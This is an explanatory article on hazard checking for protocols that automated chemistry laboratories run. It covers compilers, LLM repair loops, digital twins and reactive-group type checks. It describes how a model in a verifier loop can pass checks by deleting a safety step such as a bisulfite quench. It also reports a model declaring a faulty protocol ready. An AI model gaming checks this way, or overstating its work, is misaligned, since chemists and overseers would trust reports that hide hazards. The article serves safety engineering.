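# Checking chemical synthesis protocols for hazards before an automated laboratory runs them

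## How a synthesis plan reaches the equipment, and where it can be checked

In an automated chemistry laboratory, pumps, valves, heaters, stirrers and robot arms make compounds that a chemist would otherwise make by hand. The laboratory follows a protocol, which is a machine-readable list of operations with the reagents, amounts, vessels and conditions for each. Some of these laboratories only carry out protocols that people give them. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on earlier results. A cloud laboratory accepts experiments over the internet and runs them on its own equipment, so the person who designed an experiment may never have visited the laboratory.

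A chemist who follows a written procedure at the bench also checks it for danger, mostly out of habit. When software passes the procedure to the equipment, that check happens only if somebody has built it in. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a false sentence from a language model is undesirable, but a wrong command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce material or create a safety hazard. It is not obvious where to put the check, because several programs handle a protocol on its way to the equipment and each has different information about it.

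### From plan to device

In an ordinary oxidation, a chemist might turn an alcohol into a ketone with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, and then acidify the mixture with hydrochloric acid before collecting the product. A careful procedure destroys the leftover bleach before the acid is added, usually with a reducing agent such as sodium bisulfite, because acid and bleach react to release chlorine, a toxic gas. The plan in this example leaves out the bisulfite.

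The plan might come from the chemist, an optimizer (a program that proposes the next set of conditions from earlier results) or an AI agent (a language model that can call other software). At this point the software has reagent names and some prose. The names are enough for a crude hazard check. For example, hypochlorite and strong acids belong to reactive groups (classes of chemicals that react in similar ways) that chemists know to keep apart. But the names don't show how much of each reagent will be used or whether the two will ever come into contact.

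Next, a person or a language model rewrites the plan in a protocol language such as XDL, which describes a synthesis as steps like Add, Stir and Filter. The rewritten plan specifies amounts, vessels, temperatures and times, and not all of them come from the chemist. *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation* (Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that turns published procedures into XDL and runs them on robots. When one procedure called for dropwise addition, the system set the transfer to last 10 minutes. A German procedure called for lifting the flask halfway out of an oil bath, which the robot could not do, so the system lowered the temperature from 65 °C to 50 °C instead. Both choices look sensible, but the speed of an addition determines how fast a heat-releasing reaction warms up, and a chemist who approved only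 the original prose has not approved the addition time the robot will use.

The protocol compiler then translates the protocol into commands for a particular set of equipment. The compiler for XDL reads the script and a map of the platform, which records how the equipment is connected. "Reactor" now refers to a specific vessel, such as a 250 mL flask, so the software can work out whether the liquids will fit. A compiler may also add steps that the chemist didn't write, such as rinsing a shared tube into a waste bottle.

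The next stage is the orchestration layer, the software that schedules operations, assigns instruments and samples, and sends commands to devices. It works with specific physical items, such as a particular bottle of acid or a flask with 15 mL of liquid left over from the last run. This can introduce hazards that can't be found by reading the protocol. For example, if an earlier run put acid in the waste bottle, rinsing the bleach tube into it makes chlorine even when the protocol includes the bisulfite. However, the orchestration layer relies on records, which are wrong if someone refilled a bottle without logging it.

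A device driver turns each command into a form the instrument accepts. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a heater command specifies a target temperature and a hold time, while the driver handles the serial registers and the manufacturer's function calls. SiLA 2, a standard for laboratory instruments, similarly describes each instrument's commands and readings in a common form. Finally, the firmware, the program inside the device, reads the sensor and adjusts the power.

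The firmware has the live temperature, which the protocol's author never had, but by that stage the information about which chemicals are in the flask has been lost. A hotplate holds 60 °C in the same way whether the flask contains water or diethyl ether, which boils at 35 °C. A late check can use both physical and chemical information only if somebody designed the system to pass reagent identities along.

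### What a late discovery costs

Checking a protocol before any reagent moves takes little computing time, and the author can still correct the text and try again. However, the software has only a description of the experiment and perhaps one of the equipment, and either may differ from what is actually in the laboratory.

Problems that surface during a run cannot always wait for a person to fix them. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, describes overnight work at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots make inorganic materials from powders. When a jammed rack, a spilled sample or a missing precursor halts the work, an alert goes to a sleeping graduate student, who tries to fix the fault from bed using the laboratory's cameras. A rack of powders can often wait for that, but a flask halfway through an addition often cannot, because the reagents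 already added keep reacting, and stopping the stirrer or the cooling may make things worse.

Zhang and colleagues address the software side of the same problem. One action can succeed while the next times out, leaving the experiment in an unplanned state. Their design distinguishes commands that a device has accepted from those it has completed. It also marks operations with irreversible physical effects, so that the system can require a higher level of approval for them or forbid automatic retries. Forbidding retries matters because, if a device has added acid but the confirmation is lost, an automatic retry doubles the dose.

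Late checks are still needed, since only they can catch the acid in the waste bottle. But it is better to resolve everything that can be resolved from the text and the equipment map before the first valve opens.

### Four questions that software tends to merge

"The protocol passed validation" can mean at least four things. The table takes the bleach protocol, still without its bisulfite, through each.

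| Question | What the software compares the protocol with | Result for the bleach protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Is it well formed? | The rules of the protocol language | Passes: every step has a reagent, an amount with a unit, and a vessel |
| Can the equipment run it? | Vessel sizes, temperature ranges, connections, free instruments | Passes: 60 mL of liquid goes into a 250 mL flask at room temperature |
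| Has someone authorized it? | The user's permissions and any limits set in advance | Passes: the user may run this flask and use both reagents |
| Could it be dangerous? | What meets what, in what amount, how hot and in how closed a vessel | Fails: acid meets leftover bleach and releases chlorine |

An executability check tests whether the equipment can carry out a protocol. A hazard check tests whether carrying it out could cause a dangerous reaction, release, fire or overpressure. The two are easy to confuse because an executability check does stop some dangerous things, such as an overflowing flask, which is both a hazard and a hardware error. But it catches the overflow by checking only the volume, so it would pass any substance that fits in the flask, however hazardous.

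Pagel and colleagues ran 150 sampled procedures through their system, which turned 99.33% of them into valid XDL. 94.67% also passed the later stages, in which a language model compared the XDL with the original procedure and a simulator ran it within the robot's limits. So about one procedure in twenty produced valid XDL that either didn't match the source or couldn't run on the robot.

They also report that, with its outside data sources switched off, the system produced XDL that passed validation but set too high a temperature for refluxing a methanol solution. (Refluxing means boiling a liquid while a condenser returns the vapor to the flask.) Methanol boils at about 65 °C. The simulator catches temperatures outside the range that the equipment allows, but not temperatures that the heater can reach and that are too high for the solvent.

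Checking whether a request is authorized is also separate from checking whether it is hazardous. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent run measurements on a real instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. The work formed a campaign, a series of experiments with one goal in which earlier results inform each choice. A researcher first approved limits on the method, the number of injections and the wells that the agent could sample. Every request then passed through checks in the agent's process, the laboratory's database service, and a service on the computer beside the instrument. After submission, the system finally checked the instrument's status to catch failed launches.

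The agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks refused or deferred 12. One refusal came because the researcher had not yet switched on the agent's permission to act. Two stopped the agent from creating a second set of limits for the same experiment. The other nine concerned repeated requests, wells already in the queue, a full queue, or another session using the instrument. None concerned chemistry, and Liu and colleagues describe their checks as "operational rather than chemical." The plate contained an aromatic amine with oxidants such as potassium permanganate and hydrogen peroxide, in reactions of 0.2 mL. Chemists had reviewed the design and people had prepared the plate, so any judgment about the hazard of those mixtures came before the software's checks began. That arrangement is reasonable for 28 tiny wells, but it would be a poor one if the agent also chose what to mix, which Liu and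 colleagues name as their next extension.

### Whole protocols and step-by-step agents

Often, no complete protocol exists before the run, although everything so far has assumed one. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a 2026 review of AI in chemistry, uses an analogy from programming to distinguish compiled from interpreted automation. In compiled automation, software translates the entire protocol into machine instructions before execution. In interpreted automation, a language model takes a goal and generates one step at a time, using the result of each step to determine the next. For example, to titrate a solution until it turns purple, an agent repeatedly adds a little liquid and reads a color sensor, so the number of additions isn't known in advance.

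A program can check a compiled protocol in full before the robot performs the first step, so it can detect that acid follows bleach with no step in between. An interpreting agent issues its requests one at a time. The request to add bleach looks harmless by itself, and a check can flag the later request to add acid only if the system has tracked what the flask contains. By then the flask already contains bleach, which someone has to deal with.

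Coscientist, a system built on the language model GPT-4, worked in the interpreted way. It searched for procedures, wrote code for a liquid-handling robot during the experiment, and debugged that code when it returned errors. Automatic debugging is convenient, but the code that finally runs did not exist at the start, so nobody could have inspected it then.

Compiled protocols are predictable, but Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025) note in *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, the longer preprint of the same review, that they cannot easily adjust when a pump clogs or a reaction runs slowly. A person may have to step in or recompile the whole protocol. Both versions of the review also describe a hybrid, in which the plan stays fixed during each run and the language model may change it only between runs. Each new version then goes through formal verification again. The review's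 example of what this would catch is an executability error, an invented instruction to put 1000 mL of solvent into a 100 mL flask. The hybrid gives a hazard check a complete text to read every time, but the hazard check itself still has to be written.

### Before the run, before the command, during the run

A static check examines the text of the protocol before anything runs. A command-time check uses the laboratory's recorded state to examine one command just before the software sends it to a device. Static checks suit compiled protocols, but purely interpreted systems have to rely on command-time checks because there is little else to examine. A laboratory can run both on the same protocol, and the waste-bottle problem is a good reason to do so.

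Some laboratories try the protocol on a digital twin, a software model of the laboratory, before the real equipment runs it. This test can find only the failures that the model includes.

Live monitoring watches the experiment as it happens. Some of it lies well away from protocol checking: Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Chemist Eye*, use cameras to look for fires, missing protective equipment and injured workers. It matters here only where it changes what someone must establish beforehand, and the monitor that Zhang and colleagues propose shows how that happens. It tracks a single safety margin, the smallest of three:

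m = min { (T_crit − T) / s_T , (F_max − F) / s_F , (d − d_safe) / s_d }

T is the measured temperature and T_crit is its limit. F is the robot's contact force and F_max is its limit. The distance between the robot and protected glassware is d, and the minimum allowed is d_safe. Dividing by the fixed scales s_T, s_F and s_d makes the three quantities comparable. When the margin falls below a small positive threshold, or a sensor reading is stale or invalid, the system blocks pending actions and starts a safe response chosen in advance.

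The formula depends on T_crit, which no sensor supplies. Before the run, someone has to work out the temperature at which this particular mixture becomes dangerous and whether the planned safe response can bring it back in time. The chlorine from the bleach protocol would not change any of the formula's three terms unless the flask also overheated. Zhang and colleagues say that chemical, pressure and biological hazards outside the specification need separate controls and human approval. Their framework is also still a design, with an initial version of the control software built but the safety tests not yet done. A monitor can therefore do part of a hazard check, but only for dangers that have a sensor, a limit and a workable way to stop. Checks made before the command is sent have to cover the rest.

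### How common hazard checks are

In *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) argue that safety should be a top priority for orchestration software, but they find that most existing systems focus more on preventing hardware and software conflicts than on environmental or regulatory safety. They name five examples. AlabOS makes a task reserve every resource it needs before it starts. HELAO finishes one task before beginning another. ChemOS 2.0 recovers a failed step without restarting the workflow, OCTOPUS reschedules conflicting jobs or triggers an emergency stop, and ARChemist keeps robots out of each other's way. These protections are useful, but as Lee and colleagues describe them, none checks which chemicals are about to be combined. Because they discuss only five systems, their claim about "most" systems is best read as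 an informed judgment.

Other papers also suggest that laboratory automation needs more work on safety. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* says researchers still need to develop layers that detect physically impossible or hazardous actions before execution. *PREVENT* (2025) finds relatively few methods that let a mobile laboratory robot determine whether it is safe to proceed with a task. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) calls for safety to come to the forefront of the field's research, which implies that it is not there yet.

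This would not be a concern if a chemist read every protocol before it ran. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, place most current self-driving laboratories at a level of autonomy where people intervene only for anomalies. Software with no hazard check would not flag a missing bisulfite step as an anomaly, because it would process the shortened protocol like any other.

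Some recent designs do include chemistry. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system called VERID that tests protocols on a digital twin before execution and uses a chemical compatibility table to reject reagent combinations that could react dangerously. It draws on *Safe-SDL* (2026), a layered safety architecture for self-driving laboratories. Liu and colleagues instead suggest assessing hazards before a researcher approves the limits of a campaign, by connecting their system to El Agente Seguro, an AI agent for chemical safety.

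## What protocol compilers check

Of the protocol languages, XDL has the fullest public description of how a compiler handles chemistry. It was made for the Chemputer, a modular robot at the University of Glasgow that does ordinary flask chemistry with pumps, valves, heaters and filters. In *A universal system for digitization and automatic execution* (2020), Mehr, Craven and colleagues described the whole process of turning a published procedure into a robot run, and used it to carry out 12 syntheses from the literature.

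### From text to pump commands

An XDL file declares the reagents and the hardware, then lists the steps in order. Each step has a name and a set of properties, so "add 10 mL of acid to the reactor" becomes an Add step with a reagent, a volume and a vessel. The Cronin Group's README for the XDL software shows three calls: load the procedure, prepare it for execution on a particular platform, and execute it. Most checking happens in the first two calls.

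Loading parses the file. The parser reads the text and tests whether it follows the rules of the language.

Preparation begins with the hardware graph, a map of the connected equipment. *Digitization and validation of a chemical synthesis literature database in the ChemPU* (Rohrbach, Šiaučiulis et al., 2022) describes a graph in which each node is a device and each edge is a tube or other physical connection. Each node also records properties such as the device's temperature limits. The software works out which modules, connections, reagents and temperatures the procedure needs and compares them with the graph. A step at 87 °C, for example, needs a heater whose range includes 87 °C. If something is missing or inadequate, the software reports it, and the user can change either the graph or the procedure. The software doesn't check that the graph matches the physical setup. The chemist has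 to attach each bottle where the graph shows it, and a protocol compiles normally even if the acid is on the port marked "water."

Published procedures leave out many details that have to be filled in before a machine can run them. In the 2020 system, much of this was done by SynthReader, a program that turns English procedures into XDL by matching patterns in the text. It tracks where each reagent goes and uses a table of physical properties to work out details such as reflux temperatures. Some of the values it fills in look like defaults. *Errors are Useful Prompts* (Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2023) prints two SynthReader plans that add a liquid at a speed of 40.0, although one of the original procedures called for dropwise addition and the other gave no speed. The plan for the dropwise procedure had only one step, which added a volume of zero.

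The compiler then expands each step into smaller ones until only basic hardware operations remain. "Recrystallize" becomes heating, stirring and cooling, and each of those becomes commands to particular devices. The compiler also adds rinses for the shared tubing. The output is an executable file for that one platform. In *Chemputer and Chemputation* (2024), Cronin, Pagel and Sharma call the software that maps reactions onto hardware a "chempiler." They use "error correction" to mean keeping each step accurate enough for a long synthesis to reach its product. A step that a robot carries out accurately can still be hazardous, such as adding acid to bleach.

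### Which errors stop a protocol

The table collects the errors that the published descriptions of XDL mention. The last row comes from the simulator that Pagel and colleagues added.

| Stage | Error | Example | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Broken syntax | A step with a misspelled name | Pagel and colleagues |
| Parsing | Ill-defined unit | A temperature in milliliters | Pagel and colleagues |
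| Parsing | Missing reagent or vessel | An Add step that uses an undeclared acid | Pagel and colleagues |
| Matching to the graph | Missing or inadequate module | A heater that cannot reach 87 °C | Mehr and colleagues |
| Producing commands | Unsupported action | Filtration on a robot without a filter | Mehr and colleagues |
| Simulation | Setting out of range | A stirring speed above the stirrer's maximum | Pagel and colleagues |

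None of these errors concerns a dangerous reaction. Neither the papers nor the README describes a hazard check at any point in XDL's compilation. A library for a particular platform could contain such a check without these documents mentioning it, but a laboratory that adopts XDL should not assume that it does.

The closest thing to a hazard check is what Mehr and colleagues call "chemical compatibility rules." As they describe them, the rules determine when to rinse the tubing and with which solvent, so that one reagent doesn't contaminate the next. Rinsing may well prevent some dangerous reactions inside the tubing, but the rules don't check mixtures that the procedure itself calls for.

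In the 2020 design, an expert chemist checked for hazards. Mehr and colleagues rely on that chemist's corrections, together with a simulated run, for "reliability and safety," and the Cronin Group likewise describes an expert who checks the code for errors before the robot runs it. One of the 12 syntheses by Mehr and colleagues makes the oxidant Dess–Martin periodinane, which they considered a good candidate for automation partly because impurities can cause an explosion during its preparation. Using a robot makes this synthesis safer because nobody needs to stand next to the flask, but the chemists had to know about the risk already, since nothing in the documented compiler would have reported it.

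### Sending the errors back to a language model

A chemist who gets a compiler error in their XDL can think about the chemistry while fixing it, but when a language model writes the XDL, the error usually goes back to the model.

Skreta and colleagues built an early system of this kind, called CLAIRify. They gave GPT-3 a description of XDL and a procedure in English, and the model wrote a plan. A rule-based verifier then checked whether the plan was readable XML, whether each action existed, whether its properties were present and allowed, and whether the plan declared every reagent and piece of hardware. If the verifier found errors, it returned the plan with a list of them, and the model tried again. The loop ended when the verifier found no errors or after ten rounds.

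CLAIRify produced valid plans for 105 of 108 procedures from *Organic Syntheses*, a journal that has chemists repeat each procedure before publication. SynthReader produced valid plans for 92. CLAIRify called its verifier an average of 2.6 times per journal procedure. It also produced valid plans for all 40 simple kitchen-chemistry instructions with edible ingredients, while SynthReader produced none.

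The verifier logged 642 errors on the journal procedures. Nearly half (306) were missing properties, 174 were properties that XDL doesn't allow and 120 were wrong tags. Only 15 concerned an undeclared reagent or piece of hardware. In the kitchen tasks, which came with a list of what the robot had, undeclared items were the most common error (47 of 116). All of these errors concern form or equipment.

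A smaller test on ten procedures measured how much the error messages mattered. The model fixed none of its ten plans when they were returned marked only as incorrect, but fixed all ten when they were returned with the specific errors.

Chemists also reviewed the finished plans. They preferred CLAIRify's in 75 cases, mostly because it left out fewer actions, and SynthReader's in 13. They also found problems that the verifier had missed. Some plans reused a vessel without washing it, and some gave the temperature as "boiling point," which a heater cannot be set to.

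One plan that Skreta and colleagues present as a success has a more worrying flaw. The original procedure cools a solution of m-CPBA, a strong oxidant, to 0 °C and adds a second solution drop by drop. Both precautions limit how fast the mixture heats up. In CLAIRify's plan, the oxidant goes into vessel V1, but the cooling step applies to V2, which is still empty. The plan then transfers the second solution into V1 with no rate given. This procedure uses less than a thousandth of a mole, so the mistake would probably do no harm. But the verifier would pass the same plan at a thousand times the scale, because every step is well formed.

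### Comparing the protocol with its source

Pagel and colleagues found that checking syntax alone left too many faulty translations, so their system also compares the XDL with its source and simulates the run. A model called the critique agent makes the comparison, looking for steps that are missing or out of order. Errors from any of the three checks go back to the model that wrote the XDL, for up to six rounds. The team also changed the parser to report all syntax errors at once, which saves rounds.

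The critique agent is the stage most likely to catch a chemical hazard, but only incidentally, because it checks the translation against the source text. If a published procedure destroys the leftover bleach with bisulfite and the translation drops that step, the agent should flag the omission. It would probably have caught the cooling of the wrong flask as well. But if the source never included the bisulfite step, a faithful translation won't either, and the agent won't flag its absence.

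In a separate test on 75 procedures, Pagel and colleagues removed the supporting material the system normally consults, such as earlier translations and chemical data. The share of procedures that produced valid XDL but failed the comparison or the simulation rose from 6.7% with all of this material to 14.7% with none of it. The test counted disagreements with the source and settings outside the robot's limits, but nobody scored the protocols for hazard.

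Passing all three stages also doesn't mean that the chemistry will work. Of the six syntheses that the team ran on robots, one gave no detectable product. The published procedure specified 30 extractions, which the system treated as a misprint and changed to three. A chemist then followed the published procedure closely by hand to test whether this change had caused the failure, and the synthesis still failed. The fault was in the published procedure itself, so no check on the protocol's form could have found it.

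The three stages test whether robots can carry out a procedure, not whether it is safe for them to do so. Press coverage has blurred this distinction. Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma 5.0* describes the system as correcting the literature so that procedures can be "safely used by robots."

### Trying the protocol on a digital twin

*PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) goes further on the physical side. It describes a system that writes protocols for a biology laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory, where a robot arm carries plates of samples between a liquid handler, a sealer, a thermocycler (which heats and cools samples to copy DNA) and a plate reader.

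PRISM begins with a plan in English. One language-model agent searches the web for the method and another drafts the steps. A critique agent then looks for missing information, inconsistent volumes and gaps in the logic, and a validator agent corrects the plan and sends it back to be checked again. Hsu and colleagues tested five models from 2025 on a DNA-copying protocol, using either this team of agents or a single model doing everything, and either detailed or open-ended instructions. Only 5 of the 20 combinations reached a correct plan within three rounds of correction, and four of those used GPT-5. The test somewhat favored GPT-5, because the reference answer was a GPT-5 plan that a biologist had approved. Many of the other models' failures were due to formatting.

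The plan then becomes a file of robot commands. The laboratory's orchestration software checks that every robot in the file exists, can carry out its commands and has the right inputs. It then runs the protocol on a digital twin, which reports collisions, plates that are not where the arm reaches for them, and positions beyond the arm's range. Each error goes back to the model in plain English.

On the first attempt, five of the six models tested at this stage did not open the thermocycler and the plate reader before inserting a plate. A real robot arm would have rammed the plate into a closed lid. GPT-5 passed on its first run, two models needed two runs, and the other three needed three.

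The twin found errors that the models missed on their own. In one trial, Hsu and colleagues switched the twin off and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review its own protocol. The model fixed a conflict in which two plates needed the same place, then declared the protocol ready, although it still put plates into closed devices and turned some plates the wrong way. Newer models will presumably make fewer such mistakes, but there would still be a case for testing protocols against something outside the model.

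PRISM does not simulate liquids, chemical reactions or biology, so Hsu and colleagues have a researcher review each protocol after it passes. For example, the third protocol from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, passed every check in the simulation but left out the step of peeling the seal off the plate before the plate reader measured it. The robots could have carried out that protocol without error, but the readings would have been wrong. The model added the step once a person pointed it out.

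### A repair that leaves the hazard in place

The same thing can happen with a hazard. Suppose a language model writes the bleach protocol for a platform with a 50 mL flask and a 250 mL flask, working from a plan that leaves out the bisulfite. Its first draft puts everything in the smaller flask and gives no volume for the acid. The parser reports the missing volume, and the model fills it in from the plan. The simulator then reports that 60 mL of liquid will not fit in a 50 mL flask, so the model switches to the larger one, and this third draft passes.

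Both repairs were correct and improved the protocol, but it still makes as much chlorine as before. A critique agent would not have helped, because the protocol now matches the plan.

A worse case arises when the plan includes bisulfite but the platform has none. The verifier reports an undeclared reagent. The right response is to stop and ask for the reagent, but deleting the step also clears the error, in a single round. CLAIRify's verifier would accept the result because it doesn't check the plan against the source. In the system of Pagel and colleagues, the critique agent should flag the missing step, and restoring it would bring back the reagent error. The loop would then run out of rounds and the protocol would fail, which is the right outcome.

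### Why repair favors protocols that pass

A loop of this kind keeps changing a protocol until the checker has no more complaints. What comes out has been selected for passing. Whether it has also been selected for safety depends on whether danger makes a protocol less likely to pass:

P(hazard | pass) = P(hazard) × P(pass | hazard) / P(pass)

If the checker ignores chemistry, and dangerous protocols are as likely as safe ones to have errors of form, then P(pass | hazard) equals P(pass). By Bayes' rule, a protocol that has passed is then exactly as likely to be dangerous as one that nobody checked.

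Repair also increases the number of dangerous protocols that reach the equipment. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts contain a chemical hazard, and half of all drafts, dangerous or not, pass at the first attempt. Without repair, 500 protocols go to the robot, 10 of them dangerous. If repair raises the pass rate to 95%, 950 go to the robot, 19 of them dangerous. The share is still 2%, but repair has removed most of the formatting errors that happened to stop half the dangerous drafts. If some repairs work by deleting a step like the bisulfite quench, the share rises too.

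These figures are invented, and no measured ones are available. The tests of CLAIRify, PRISM and the system of Pagel and colleagues all counted errors of form, equipment or fidelity to a source or reference. None counted hazards before and after the loop. Hsu and colleagues address the risk with human review, which is partly meant to make sure that the model has not changed something the experiment depends on while fixing physical problems.

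A good language model might add the bisulfite without being asked, since mixing acid and bleach is a textbook way to make chlorine, and newer models probably often will catch hazards of this kind. But the loop would have accepted the protocol with or without the bisulfite, so the safety would come from the model and not from the check. Hsu and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which leading models missed critical laboratory hazards more than 30% of the time. Current models may do better, but a laboratory would still want a check that doesn't depend on the model that wrote the protocol.

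Adding a hazard check to the loop would help a great deal, and CLAIRify's ten-procedure test suggests that models would act on a specific warning. But the loop would still select for protocols that pass its checks, including those with hazards the new check misses. For example, if the check looks only for bleach and acid in the same flask, a model can pass it by moving the acid to a second flask, even if both flasks later drain into the same waste bottle.

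### What executability checks contribute

Executability checks are still useful. They prevent damage, and a hazard check would have very little to analyze without them.

Much of the value of protocol compilers comes from making chemists specify details that prose leaves vague. Rohrbach and colleagues point out that XDL requires details such as how fast to add a reagent when the speed matters, or how many times to replace the air in a flask with inert gas. They translated 103 reactions into XDL and ran 53 of them on robots, with yields and purities comparable to the published ones. "Validated" in their database refers to those results, not to a safety review. Still, a chemist reviewing one of these protocols for hazards can see a specific addition rate instead of "dropwise," which is too vague to assess.

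A program can use the same information. According to Mehr and colleagues, XDL keeps a model of the hardware and the chemicals in it at every point in the procedure. This model provides most of what a program needs to catch the missing bisulfite. At each Add step, the program would list what the vessel already contains and look up whether the added chemical reacts dangerously with any of it. The compiler for BioScript, a language for programmable laboratory devices, includes a similar check. Record formats are also starting to include information that such checks need. For instance, the Open Reaction Database's *Protocol Documentation* calls for workup steps, which include destroying leftover bleach, to be listed in the order chemists perform them.

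*LabBuilder* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which generates floor plans for automated laboratories, shows how little a protocol compiler might need to add to check for some hazards. It describes 176 reagents, instruments and pieces of infrastructure by shape, function and safety properties. Much as an XDL compiler might, it checks each protocol for items that don't exist and steps in invalid places. Because its equipment and reagent records include safety properties, it can also check some safety constraints, and it scores finished layouts on matters such as whether flammable reagents are isolated. It considers where reagents are placed but doesn't predict what happens when they mix.

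Protocols cannot yet express some of the information a hazard check needs. Pagel and colleagues collected 350 steps that XDL could not express and proposed 26 additions, including control over the rate of heating and cooling. Their version of XDL also had no step for adjusting pH, so the system estimated a volume of reagent and marked the step as one it could not execute precisely. A parser will accept any volume, but whether the estimate is safe depends on what is in the flask and how strongly it reacts with the reagent.

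## Checking the order in which reagents meet

A compiler can check every addition against what the vessel already contains, even on branches that a particular run may never take. Passing this check proves that no listed pair of incompatible chemicals will meet, as long as the laboratory follows the protocol.

The most developed example is BioScript, a programming language for biochemistry on small chips that move droplets across a grid of electrodes. *BioScript* (Ott, Loveless and colleagues, 2018) describes programs that read like recipes. One copies DNA by heating a droplet through 50 cycles. On each cycle, it weighs the droplet and adds fresh liquid if too much has evaporated. Nobody can know in advance how often it will add liquid, so a check made before the run has to cover every case.

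### Reactive groups as types

In programming, a type is a label that determines which operations a program may apply to a value. For example, a compiler can reject a program that multiplies a number by a name before the program runs. BioScript uses reactive groups as the types of its liquids, so its compiler can likewise reject a protocol that mixes an acid with an oxidizer.

The groups come from a classification that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publish as CAMEO Chemicals. BioScript uses a version with about 9,800 chemicals in 68 groups. Those chemicals form about 48 million pairs, while the groups form only 2,346, counting each group paired with itself. A chemical can belong to several groups, according to CAMEO Chemicals' *Browse Reactive Group Datasheets*, and the materials in BioScript's test programs belonged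 to three on average. BioScript therefore represents a liquid's type as a set of groups, called a union type.

The classification rates each combination as Compatible, Caution or Incompatible. From these ratings, Ott and colleagues computed a table with a cell for each pair of groups. Their program checks every chemical in one group against every chemical in the other. If any combination is Incompatible, the cell stays undefined, and BioScript won't mix anything from the first group with anything from the second. Otherwise the cell lists the groups that the mixture may contain, including those of any new product, which a chemistry library works out. A Caution rating doesn't make a cell undefined, so the check lets those mixtures through.

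Each defined cell also includes the two groups that were combined. In a shorter summary, also called *BioScript*, Ott, Loveless and colleagues (2021) explain that when an acid and a base react to make salt water, some molecules of each remain unreacted. A mixture therefore has every group of every ingredient, as does any later mixture that contains it.

### The rule for mixing

In the notation of Ott and colleagues, the typing rule for a mixing step is:

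```
Γ, X ⊢ x₁ : ∪Matᵢ      Γ, X ⊢ x₂ : ∪Matⱼ      Γ, X ⊢ t : ℝ
interact-abs(Matᵢ, Matⱼ) ⊆ Γ(x)   for each i and j
────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
Γ, X ⊢ x := mix x₁ with x₂ for t,   (X \ {x₁, x₂}) ∪ {x}
```

The compiler accepts the step below the bar if the conditions above it hold. Γ gives the type of each variable, and X is the set of variables whose liquid the program hasn't used yet. Matᵢ and Matⱼ are reactive groups, and interact-abs is the table.

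The program may mix x₁ with x₂ for a time t if both are liquids that are still available, t is a number, and the table has an entry for every pairing of a group in x₁ with a group in x₂. The type of the result, x, must include every group in those entries. After the mix, x is available, and x₁ and x₂ no longer are. If x₁ has three groups and x₂ has two, the compiler makes six lookups and rejects the step if any of the six cells is undefined.

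The rule combines two of the checks that software tends to merge. Tracking X is an executability check, because it stops a program from using a droplet that has already gone into a mixture, and the table lookup is a hazard check. A program can fail either check, and the two failures need quite different repairs.

Scientists don't have to write the types themselves. The compiler collects the conditions from every step and passes them to Z3, a program that determines whether any assignment of types satisfies them all. If none does, the compiler rejects the program as potentially hazardous. The rejection doesn't identify the step at fault, and Ott and colleagues leave better error messages to future work. This missing detail would matter a good deal if a language model had to repair the program, since the model in CLAIRify's small test needed specific error messages to fix its plans.

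### The same check, vessel by vessel

For flask chemistry, it is more natural to follow the contents of vessels through the protocol. Type systems correspond to data-flow analysis, the method by which compilers work out what a variable may contain at each point in a program. Adapted to vessels, the check looks like this:

1. Assign each reagent its set of reactive groups.
2. Start each vessel with an empty set, or with the groups that an earlier run left there.
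3. At each addition, look up every incoming group against every group already in the vessel. If the table forbids a pair, report the step and the pair. Otherwise, add the incoming groups and those of any products to the vessel's set.
4. At each transfer, treat the whole set of the source vessel as the incoming groups. The source keeps its set until a step washes it.
5. At a branch, follow each side separately from the same starting sets. Where the sides rejoin, give each vessel the union of its two sets.
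6. At a loop, go through the steps once, merge the resulting sets with the ones from before, and repeat until no set changes.

The sixth step always ends, because the merged sets can only grow and there are only 68 groups. With five vessels, the checker can add at most 340 entries, even if the robot will repeat the loop thousands of times.

Some hazards appear only when a loop repeats. Suppose flask 1 contains bleach, flask 2 starts empty, and each pass of a loop drains flask 2 into flask 1 and then puts acid in flask 2. The first pass adds nothing to the bleach, but the second drains the acid into it. A checker that checked only one pass would accept the protocol.

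### Bleach, acid and water

CAMEO Chemicals lists basic salts and strong oxidizing agents among the reactive groups for calcium hypochlorite, which is closely related to the compound in household bleach. A simplified table with three groups shows how the check works. Bleach has the groups {oxidizer, water}, dilute hydrochloric acid has {acid, water}, and water has {water}. The only forbidden pair is oxidizer with acid.

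For example, a protocol might add water, then bleach, then acid to one flask. After the first two steps, the flask's set is {water, oxidizer}. The third step adds {acid, water}, so the checker finds the forbidden pair of oxidizer and acid and rejects the protocol at that step. Adding the acid before the bleach gives the same result.

Suppose the protocol instead puts the water and bleach in flask 1 and the acid in flask 2. The sets are {water, oxidizer} and {acid, water}. No step combines the contents of the two flasks, so the checker accepts the protocol. If someone later adds steps that drain both flasks into one waste bottle, the checker accepts the first drain and rejects the second.

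Branches can cause false alarms. Suppose the robot measures the pH of some other sample, then adds dilute acid to an empty flask if the reading is high, or water if it is low. Later, it adds water to the flask if that same reading was high, or bleach if it was low. No run adds both acid and bleach, but a checker that treats the two choices as independent will warn that the two could mix.

| Point in the protocol | Flask after a high reading | Flask after a low reading | What the checker records |
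|---|---|---|---|
| Where the first branch rejoins | Dilute acid | Water | {acid, water} |
| During the second branch | Dilute acid and water | Water and bleach | Acid may meet oxidizer: rejected |

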